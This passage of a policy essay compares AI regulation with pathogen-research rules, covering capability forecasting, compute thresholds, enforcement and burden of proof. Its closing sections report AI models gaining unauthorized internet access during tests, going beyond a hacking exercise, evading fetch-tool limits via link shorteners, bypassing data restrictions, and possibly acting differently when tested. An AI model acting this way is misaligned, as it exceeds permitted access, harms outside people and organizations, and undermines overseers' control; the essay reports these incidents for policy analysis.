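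Later evidence partly supports both positions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. The dispute matters less for regulation than it seems to, because an attacker does harm by completing the task, and the jump occurs in task completion.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how reliably performance can be forecast, using 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models of different sizes. Performance followed a simple, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others it fell as models improved, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. Small changes in method also affected the pattern. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two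 sets of experiments, and they acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem.

Other researchers have reported much smaller errors under favorable conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), formulas fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the researchers fitted the formulas only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than guessing. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts on the benchmark studied were useful when they drew on models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, but became unreliable when the models had less.

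The dangerous case is usually the one these methods exclude. If every small model scores zero on a test of bioweapons knowledge, there is no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around this by making the test easier. They gave small models part of a worked solution, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. They then fitted one formula to compute and help together. Without the adjustments for a minimum and maximum score, it is

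accuracy ≈ σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)

Here *C* is the logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters), *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Data from small models that receive help are enough to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. Setting *H* to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without help.

The new method cut the median prediction error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several families of models and tests of mathematics and expert knowledge. In one case, an ordinary scaling law fitted to two small models predicted a score close to 100 percent for a larger model that scored 12 percent, while the new method was off by 3 points. In the longest forecast, the researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points. For that forecast, a stronger model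 that had seen the solutions guided the small models' choice of words.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast an ability before it appears, but the experiment did not include models as large as those that regulators worry about. Its largest model took 10²³ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American ones. The researchers have not tried the method on tests of dangerous abilities, but recommend doing so. They also trained several copies of most of the small models and averaged the results. With only one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

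The method also needs correct worked solutions. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, somebody would have to write down how to make one. The 2010 committee's warning about prediction and design applies here too.

Outsiders also often lack the data they need to make predictions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones and turned into an audit of the evidence. Few records connected a model's abilities to the resources used to make it, benchmarks changed between versions, and many observations came from the same few sources. A regulator could require developers to supply better records in the future, but could do little to improve past ones.

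### During training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one, which should make forecasting easier. A finished model has used only twice as much compute as its halfway checkpoint, which is well within the range where scaling laws have worked.

A checkpoint can still mislead because it has not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail a test that the finished model would pass. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by estimating the upper range of performance that models reach after later training. That range is more useful to a regulator than an average because the danger comes from what somebody could get out of the model. Giving a checkpoint hints may also help. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention another group that ranked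 models at this early stage by letting them continue from the opening of a successful attempt.

OpenAI gave an early warning about its model GPT-6 Astra. It rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out this level. The company said only that Astra might be Critical, which is much easier to judge from incomplete evidence than whether it would be. A law could use the same standard, as British rules on modified microbes do when they require stricter containment in doubtful cases.

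### After training

Once a model exists, testers can measure its abilities directly, but they still have to predict what it would do outside the test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, but the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run.

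*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, left the network without active defenders and, because of a setup error, gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. A real company with people watching its network would be harder to attack.

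Anyone extrapolating from Sol's results on this network would have predicted another zero, but there were signs in the results on smaller tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on such tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol succeeded in 94 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks and 85 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra reached 100 percent on both. On evading detection the two were almost equal, at 51 and 52 percent. Gains of this size could take an attack that chains many such steps from almost never working to almost always working, as in the arithmetic of the 20-step task. Nobody has shown that this happened on Zero Energy, but a regulator who wants advance notice should probably track the steps as well as the complete attack.

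The same example shows how much a finding about a model's danger depends on the test. Irregular found in September that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI said its own results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The two organizations used different targets, so both findings can be correct. A rule that applied to models able to "attack hardened systems" would have to specify which systems.

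A model's test score also depends on the tools around it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on a set of real software problems with a simple setup. Another group had got 62 percent from the same model with a more elaborate setup. A low score therefore shows what one tester got out of a model, and a more skilled or patient tester may get more.

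Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 98 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Such tests can no longer distinguish this model from a better one. On a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Some of the difference may arise because models can learn about older flaws from their training data. A law that set a threshold score on a named test would go out of date much as a list of named models would.

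Extending the trend in test results has not been reliable either. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times over a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times over a year, and the next leading models then did significantly better than the new trend. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and a regulator who had treated it as one would have underestimated progress both times.

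### How well each risk factor predicts danger

Training compute tracks general ability, but Pimpale and colleagues tested how well it predicts specific results. They took 38 models and six benchmarks, withheld the newer models' scores, and used six methods to predict how the leading ones would perform. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an overall measure of ability, either a rating from people who compare chatbots' answers or a single number that summarizes many benchmarks, and used that to predict the score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

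| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Rating by users | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of many benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecast used the release date and ignored compute. There were few leading models to predict, so small differences in the table mean little. But the result is plausible, because the release date also reflects improvements in algorithms. Those improvements also make the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold more capable every year.

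Distillation weakens compute further as a proxy. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of a large model's answers. By the approximation used for training compute, this takes

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

which is less than a fiftieth of the European threshold. Counting the work of writing the answers doesn't change much. If the large model has 400 billion parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token, the writing takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the total is still only about a tenth of the threshold. The small model will usually be weaker overall, but it may keep much of a narrow skill that the answers demonstrate.

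Training compute also excludes the computing done when people use a model, which helped o1-mini do so well for its size. Users can also retry a task. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Retrying helps most when the user can easily tell success from failure. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while somebody trying to make a pathogen might need a laboratory to check each attempt. Training compute may therefore be a worse proxy for the risk of hacking than for the risk of biological weapons.

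Other developers soon match the abilities of the leading developers' models. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading models with public weights did as well on 70 small hacking tasks as the best closed models of four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not measure how much compute the models used or whether distillation had helped, so this is not direct evidence against compute thresholds. It does mean that a forecast about the most advanced models soon becomes relevant to many others.

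Training data affects which abilities a model acquires. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same. The relationship can shift when developers change the data, and Lourie and colleagues found cases where changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better. For specialized models, training data is probably the most informative thing a regulator can check beforehand. A model trained only on crop genes, for example, is unlikely to design a human virus. Training data is less informative for general-purpose models, which are mostly trained on huge collections of text that touch on nearly every subject. Users can also train a model with public weights on whatever the developer left out.

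Capability scores are the most direct measure of danger available to a regulator. In experiments by Pimpale and colleagues, a summary of a model's scores on other benchmarks predicted its score on a new one with a typical error of 6.8 points, compared with 10.2 points for predictions from compute. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about a model from ordinary tests before running expensive ones. But the summary captures only about 80 percent of the variation between models, and it would miss a model's unusual talent for virology. Scores are also unavailable until training is at least partly done.

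Autonomy, meaning how far a model acts without human direction, combines the ability to carry out long tasks alone, which tests like Zero Energy measure, with a tendency to do things nobody asked for. The two need to be measured separately. Of 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from a single model, which suggests that the tendency varies a lot between models. Compute and test scores are unlikely to reveal it. For now it is the hardest of these factors to forecast, and the only sound way to judge it is to watch the model at work.

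### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose 4 out of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 dangerous models and 0.1 × 196 = 19.6 harmless ones, so fewer than 4 of its roughly 23 flags will be correct.

A regulator can improve on this by using a more specific test or testing fewer models. Suppose a compute threshold first reduced the 200 models to 40, including all 4 dangerous ones.

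| | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 models, 90% specific | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% |
| 200 models, 99% specific | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 40 models, 90% specific | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |

A crude proxy can thus make a later test much more informative, even if the proxy alone could not justify any restriction. This benefit disappears if the dangerous models are among the 160 that nobody tests, as a distilled model or a small biological model might be.

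How many false alarms a regulator can accept depends on what a flag leads to. If 20 harmless models are flagged, their developers spend some time and money when the next step is a more careful test, but lose the models when it is a ban. The 2010 committee made a similar judgment when it kept uncertain predictions out of the select agent rules but was willing to use them for a yellow flag.

All of this assumes that the test's accuracy is known, but accuracy is hard to measure when the danger is rare. To measure sensitivity, testers need models they already know to be dangerous, and this example has only four. A perfect score on those four could be luck, since a test that misses half of all dangerous models would still catch all four about one time in 16.

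## How each design is enforced

A regulator that can forecast danger well still has to enforce its rule. The people it covers must know that it applies to them, and someone must be able to prove that it does if they disagree. Officials must find out what those people do, and the penalty for a breach must be large enough to deter them.

### Knowing that a rule applies

American courts can strike down a criminal law as unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, and still more when the government attaches conditions to its own grants. The 2026 pathogen policy consists mostly of funding conditions, so it could probably survive with wording that would be risky in a criminal statute. A law that threatened AI developers with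 prison would have to be more precise.

Lists make clear in advance what is regulated, and researchers seem to value that. In a 2009 survey of American biodefense researchers, 41 percent preferred the clear guidance of the select agent rules to the biosafety handbook, which leaves more to judgment. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who report the figure, point out that the survey does not show what the other 59 percent thought. Researchers also had to interpret the handbook themselves, so they may have disliked the lack of an official answer more than the use of judgment.

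US drug law is a better test because Congress has regulated the same kind of danger in several ways. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs by name in five schedules. Chemists learned to alter listed drugs slightly to make legal substances with much the same effects. Congress responded with the Analogue Act of 1986, which covers unlisted substances that are "substantially similar" to listed ones.

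The Supreme Court considered what this requires of prosecutors in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold white powders known as "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia, comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of his labels said that the contents were not for human consumption, or that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. A jury convicted him on nine counts after the trial judge told it, in effect, that it could convict him even if he knew nothing about the legal status or chemistry of what he sold.

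The Supreme Court found this instruction inadequate and sent the case back to the appeals court. To convict somebody of distributing an analogue, prosecutors now have to prove that:

- its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II
- its effect on the nervous system is at least substantially similar too, or the seller claimed or intended that it would be
- the seller intended people to consume it
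- the seller knew either that the law controlled the substance, or which substance it was and the features that make it an analogue

The Act joins the structure and effect tests with "or", but the government accepted in this case that it had to meet both.

McFadden also argued that the Act would be too vague unless the Court adopted his stricter reading of the knowledge requirement. The Court replied that the statute was clear on this point and that, in any case, requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion. The requirement protects people who would otherwise break the law by accident, but it doesn't help a careful chemist who wants to know beforehand whether two molecules are "substantially similar".

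Chief Justice Roberts thought that knowing a substance's identity should not be enough to convict someone. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also take as recreational drugs. Of the two, the law controls only hydrocodone, but someone who has not read the list may not know that, so even a list does not give everyone notice.

When a rule based on risk factors requires proof of knowledge, somebody who never learns what a substance does is harder to convict. This rewards ignorance, as a capability trigger for AI models can. Prosecutors can partly get around the problem by using circumstantial evidence, such as concealment. Under the stricter 2026 pathogen policy, a researcher who fails "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research can lose funding, whether or not the failure was deliberate. A government can more easily punish an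 honest failure to notice with the loss of a grant than with prison.

### From similar drugs to a defined class

The Analogue Act proved slow to enforce. The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) told Congress that the Act "requires untrained juries to evaluate scientific submissions from multiple, competing experts", and that courts had reached inconsistent results. Each new jury also has to consider the chemistry afresh. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* adds that some synthetic drugs may not qualify as analogues at all, for example because their effects are unpredictable.

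Listing drugs by name did not keep up with new variants of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) individually listed 16 variants between May 2016 and February 2018, and sometimes encountered another within weeks of announcing the last one. In February 2018, it temporarily placed a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Congress extended this order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), and made it permanent in July 2025.

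The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) defines fentanyl-related substances by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms with another. A chemist can check this from the structure alone, so nobody has to show that a substance affects people as fentanyl does or argue about whether two substances are substantially similar. Congress in effect replaced a risk factor with a proxy that was easier to prove. A 2019 bill would instead have covered every drug that works through the same receptor as morphine, which is much closer to a definition by danger.

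A structural definition covers both too much and too little. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the class of fentanyl-related substances includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Some may be inactive, while strong opioids with a different structure, such as the nitazenes, fall outside the class. In 2021 the Justice Department supported a version of the law with a procedure for removing substances that turned out to have little potential for abuse, but the 2025 Act has no fast procedure of this kind.

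The Act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that fit the definition, which gives people something to look up. The Act states that a substance that fits the definition is covered even if it isn't on the list. The EU's published list of AI models with systemic risk works much the same way for models above the compute threshold.

The Justice Department credits the class order with a large drop in new fentanyl variants. It cites *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, which found that police and other agencies' encounters with variants not listed by name fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. But China imposed its own controls on the whole class in May 2019, and the DEA had listed 11 variants by name shortly before its order. Listing those variants may have removed them from the count without making them less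 common.

The Justice Department found only eight federal prosecutions involving substances in the class between February 2018 and the end of 2020. The low number could mean that the order was a successful deterrent or that it added little to existing law. The R Street Institute's *Want to keep winning the overdose war?* points out that the Analogue Act already allowed prosecution of novel drugs. The history shows fairly clearly that prosecutors who had both a list and a similarity test found the test so laborious that they asked for something closer to a list.

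### Who has to prove it

To prove that a laboratory holds a select agent, the government has to identify the organism. A test can usually do this, though it can be difficult at the boundaries of a species. Applying a rule based on risk factors requires judging whether something is dangerous enough to be covered, and the evidence will often be inconclusive. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

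*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator name categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers have to show their activities stay below those levels. As an illustration, the paper suggests 1 in 100,000 as the acceptable level for a major global security risk from biological weapons made with AI. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

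A developer could not meet such a standard by testing alone. If a system passes *n* independent and realistic trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To get below 1 in 100,000 would take

*n* ≈ 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 trials

and each trial would have to resemble a real opportunity for catastrophe. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining known failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable figures. Wasil and colleagues therefore also want evidence about a model's internal workings and how its developer trained it, but they acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that would add much to a safety case.

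A threshold of 1 in 100,000, applied literally, might stop every advanced model, including harmless ones. A regulator would more likely accept a well-argued case that fell short of proof. Developers would then need to know in advance what kind of argument is good enough, which raises the problem of fair notice again.

A draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, puts the burden on the government. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing it to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,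 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, DC, would make the decision.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of these kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time.

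The word "imminent" may cause the most trouble. A cyberattack can follow a model's release within hours, but someone using a model to make a pathogen might need months in a laboratory. A judge might reasonably decide that the pathogen risk was serious but not imminent. If the developer then published the model's weights, no later order could recall every copy.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were also angry. Anthropic said a passage that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

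A reasonable argument for making the government prove its claim to a court is that officials who can block a model on suspicion can also block one for political reasons, or out of caution they don't have to justify. NIH's suspension of tuberculosis studies in 2025 shows how broadly officials can apply a loosely worded description of danger when they don't have to prove anything first. But a court deciding whether a risk is catastrophic and imminent would have to hear competing experts on a hard technical question, much as juries do under the Analogue Act, and rule quickly.

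These two proposals would treat the same evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. If a law had set that level as the limit and made developers prove that their models were below it, this admission would have been enough to prevent the release, but it would not have been enough to block anything under Anthropic's draft.

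The law can also divide the burden, as the EU AI Act does by presuming systemic risk above its compute threshold and letting the developer argue otherwise. The 2026 pathogen policy puts most of the burden on researchers.

### Checking what people do

The best evidence on inspections comes from the select agent program. In *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, Bjork and Sosin (2017) studied 296 CDC-led inspections from 2014 and 2015. Inspectors recorded 2,267 breaches of the biosafety and security rules, nearly eight per inspection, and the researchers graded each by how serious it seemed.

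| Share of breaches in the upper risk levels | Announced inspections | Unannounced inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 12% | 21% |
| Security | 7% | 18% |

Two former officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that laboratories clean up and even "fudge data" before an announced visit, which would explain the difference. But the figures show the share of breaches found that were serious, not the number of serious breaches per visit. If announced inspections are more thorough and find more minor faults, serious ones will make up a smaller share even if nobody hides anything. Inspectors may also pick laboratories they already distrust for unannounced visits. Bjork and Sosin concluded only that more unannounced inspections "may be beneficial".

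The CDC aims to make 30 percent of its inspections unannounced. It missed this goal in 2013 and 2014, when it concentrated on announced visits for training, and exceeded it in 2015, according to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general. Laboratories must also inspect themselves, but 15 of the 24 inspectors HHS OIG surveyed said these internal inspections were not always thorough enough.

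A list makes some of this work simple. Inspectors can compare the vials in a freezer with the laboratory's records, and such discrepancies were the largest group of serious security breaches in the 2014–15 study. Under a rule based on risk factors, an inspector would also have to judge whether any unlisted project in the building might be dangerous enough to be covered, which can't be determined from an inventory.

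Enforcing a risk-based system also takes more expertise. Select agent inspectors mostly have advanced degrees in relevant fields, and laboratory staff generally think they are competent, but internal reviews in 2015 and 2016 found that their skills and methods varied. A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some of her colleagues came straight from university and started work after five days of training. She thought many knew one field well but would struggle with the broader judgments that a risk-based system requires. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to hire qualified inspectors, since it would be competing with AI companies for the same people.

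Officials may also avoid making such judgments because they fear blame. An interviewee who had worked for the CDC and later for a high-containment laboratory had the impression that the agency's leaders were afraid of risk assessment. If an accident happens under a checklist, the CDC can say that the laboratory should have followed it, whereas the CDC would be responsible for the mistake if it had assessed the risk itself and been wrong. This is one person's impression, but it would help explain why several recommendations to make the program more risk-based have changed so little.

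The fear that using judgment creates legal risk may be misplaced. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but it generally protects decisions that involve official discretion. It does not protect failures to follow a specific mandatory instruction, so an inspector who skips a required item may create more legal risk than one who uses judgment badly. But using judgment also carries political risk, and an official who wants to avoid that has good reason to prefer a checklist or to treat every doubtful case as dangerous.

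Checks are no use if people ignore the results. Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax after its own tests showed that treatment had not brought the material below the permitted level. In 2015 the health department recommended considering independent tests of select agent material. Anderson-Samways and Acharya guess that the department thought Dugway would have found an outsider's result harder to ignore.

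AI laws rely more on documents than on inspections. California's SB 53 created no inspectorate, so the state depends on what developers publish and report, and on employees, whom the law protects if they disclose certain dangers. The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, get access to a model and evaluate it or have independent experts do so. Even in direct testing, AI models can sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently during it, a problem pathogen inspectors don't face.

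### Punishing a breach

The 2026 pathogen policy relies heavily on written statements. The researcher first attests whether a project is covered. A university official then certifies that the application is accurate, and the university attests that the researcher answered correctly. Each year, the national review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the attestations that a project is not covered.

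If the review body audited the full 25 percent, it would have a one in four chance of selecting a single false attestation. If a university submitted ten false attestations, the chance of selecting at least one would be 94 percent (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Random audits are therefore much better at exposing repeated concealment than a single dishonest project, which might be the most dangerous one. The policy also sets no minimum, so the review body could comply without auditing anyone.

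An audit of this kind requires a second opinion on each project, because there is no fact to look up. If agencies received 20,000 negative attestations in a year and audited a quarter of them at four hours each, the audits would take 20,000 hours, or roughly the working year of ten people. Nearly all of that time would go to projects that were never in doubt. Auditors could use their time better by first selecting work with unusual organisms or methods, but they would then be relying on something like a list.

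The US Government can punish a violation by cutting off current funding immediately and barring the researcher or institution from federal life sciences funds for up to five years. It can also hold an institution responsible for what its researchers do. Every grant and contract must state that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This allows cases under the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens, including colleagues, can bring such cases for the government and keep part of what it recovers.

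The policy's loose definitions make a false attestation hard to prove, because two experts can honestly disagree about whether a risk is "substantial". But the Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about pharmacies' prices, that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed. A researcher who told a colleague in writing that an experiment would probably make a virus more transmissible, and then attested that it would not, could not escape liability by showing that somebody else might have read the definition differently. The Act therefore works better against dishonest judgments than careless ones.

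The table compares the penalties with those for select agents and under two of the main AI laws.

| Rules | Most serious penalty | Can officials stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Up to ten years in prison | Yes, by suspending or revoking a registration |
| 2026 pathogen policy | Up to five years without federal life sciences funding, plus liability for false claims | Only by withdrawing federal money |
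| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the European AI law is about $300 million, 300 times the $1 million maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. SB 53 penalizes only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The Californian law probably works mainly through publicity and the prospect of fines for repeated violations.

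California has made breaches easier to prove by letting the Attorney General seek a penalty when a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework. A court can compare what the company did with what it wrote, without deciding how dangerous a model is. But a company can limit its liability by promising little, and a vague framework written by the company creates the same uncertainty as a vague law.

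The AI laws do not yet have an enforcement record to compare with the select agent program's suspensions and revocations. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until that August.

### Which design is easier to game

People often say that lists are harder to game because they leave less room for interpretation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya find this plausible but call the evidence "very ambiguous". Whether lists are harder to game also differs between coverage and safety measures, because people evade the two in different ways.

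Fixed checklists make it harder for a friendly or captured inspector to pass a bad laboratory, since anyone can see which items it failed. They also show laboratories what to prepare. The select agent program's information system lets laboratories preview the items that an inspection will assess, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. An earlier presentation with the same title (2023) was meant partly to help them "gauge likely focus areas during upcoming inspections". It reported an average of 3.6 breaches per inspection from 2019 to 2022, less than half the figure from 2014 and 2015, although the program had changed how it categorized findings and had moved some document reviews online. Better preparation could account for some of the fall. Preparation is not always gaming, since it can include real improvements such as repairing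 ventilation before an inspection.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping checklists secret, updating them often, making unannounced visits and combining checklists with risk assessment. Keeping the duties themselves secret would conflict with fair notice, so a regulator could publish what it requires and keep only its tests secret. Secret tests have a further advantage for AI models, because developers can train a model to do well on tests they have seen.

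The strongest evidence on coverage is against lists. Underground chemists designed new fentanyl variants to stay off the schedules, and could do so faster than the DEA could add names. This worked because their customers wanted the effect and did not care which molecule produced it. Select agent lists are harder to evade this way, because a scientist who studies plague usually needs plague bacteria. AI developers' customers are more like the drug buyers, since they want a model's abilities and do not particularly care about its name or how much compute went into it.

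Broader definitions have not ended evasion either. McFadden's labels copied the Analogue Act's language to deny that his powders met it. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher could describe an experiment as a study of how a virus evades vaccines and leave out that it might produce a virus that can. People can sometimes get around a rule that depends on purpose or expectation by changing only the description, whereas getting around a list requires changing the thing itself. Officials can detect this by reading emails and laboratory notebooks, but usually only after they have a reason to look.

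## Whether frontier AI is enough like pathogen research for the model to apply

The case for regulating AI as governments regulate pathogen research is an argument from analogy. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Both activities can cause harm during development, before anyone releases anything.
2. In both, the worst harms are rare and extreme, and experts disagree about how likely they are.
3. Both fields change faster than legislators can rewrite the law.
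4. In pathogen research, lists cope badly with these conditions and risk factors cope better.

The conclusion is that rules for frontier AI should be based on risk factors too. The first three premises closely follow Anderson-Samways and Acharya's reasons for comparing the two fields. The fourth has the least evidence. Lists do miss engineered pathogens, but the broadest American rule without a list dates only from July 2026. Canada's is older, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya think well of it, mostly because of how it is written and what other experts say about it. So even if the first three premises are true, they show that lists of AI systems would work badly but don't show that rules based on risk factors would work well.

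### Harm during development

A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that pathogen research is unusual among regulated activities. Cars and financial products do their damage as finished products, but select agents are dangerous before the research begins. AI differs from select-agent research because its ingredients are mostly chips, text and electricity. Gain-of-function research is a closer match for AI, because a scientist may start with a mild pathogen and end up with a dangerous one that is still inside the laboratory.

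In 2023 there was little evidence that AI could do harm before release. The concerns were that someone might steal a model or, more speculatively, that a model might develop dangerous aims in training. In 2026 there were real incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests before deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in its first search. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found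 nothing else as serious.

Other testers had similar trouble. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, the model went beyond it in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

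Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds smaller cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

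The October report supports the first premise less than it seems to, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and a rule that began at release would have covered it. The report does show that a model can do harm while its developer is testing or using it, which is a reason to regulate what happens inside the company. The incidents with early and internal models are better evidence. People made several of these incidents possible by connecting a test to the internet or switching off safeguards. If anything, this strengthens the comparison with laboratories, where accidents also tend to involve a lapse by the people in charge.

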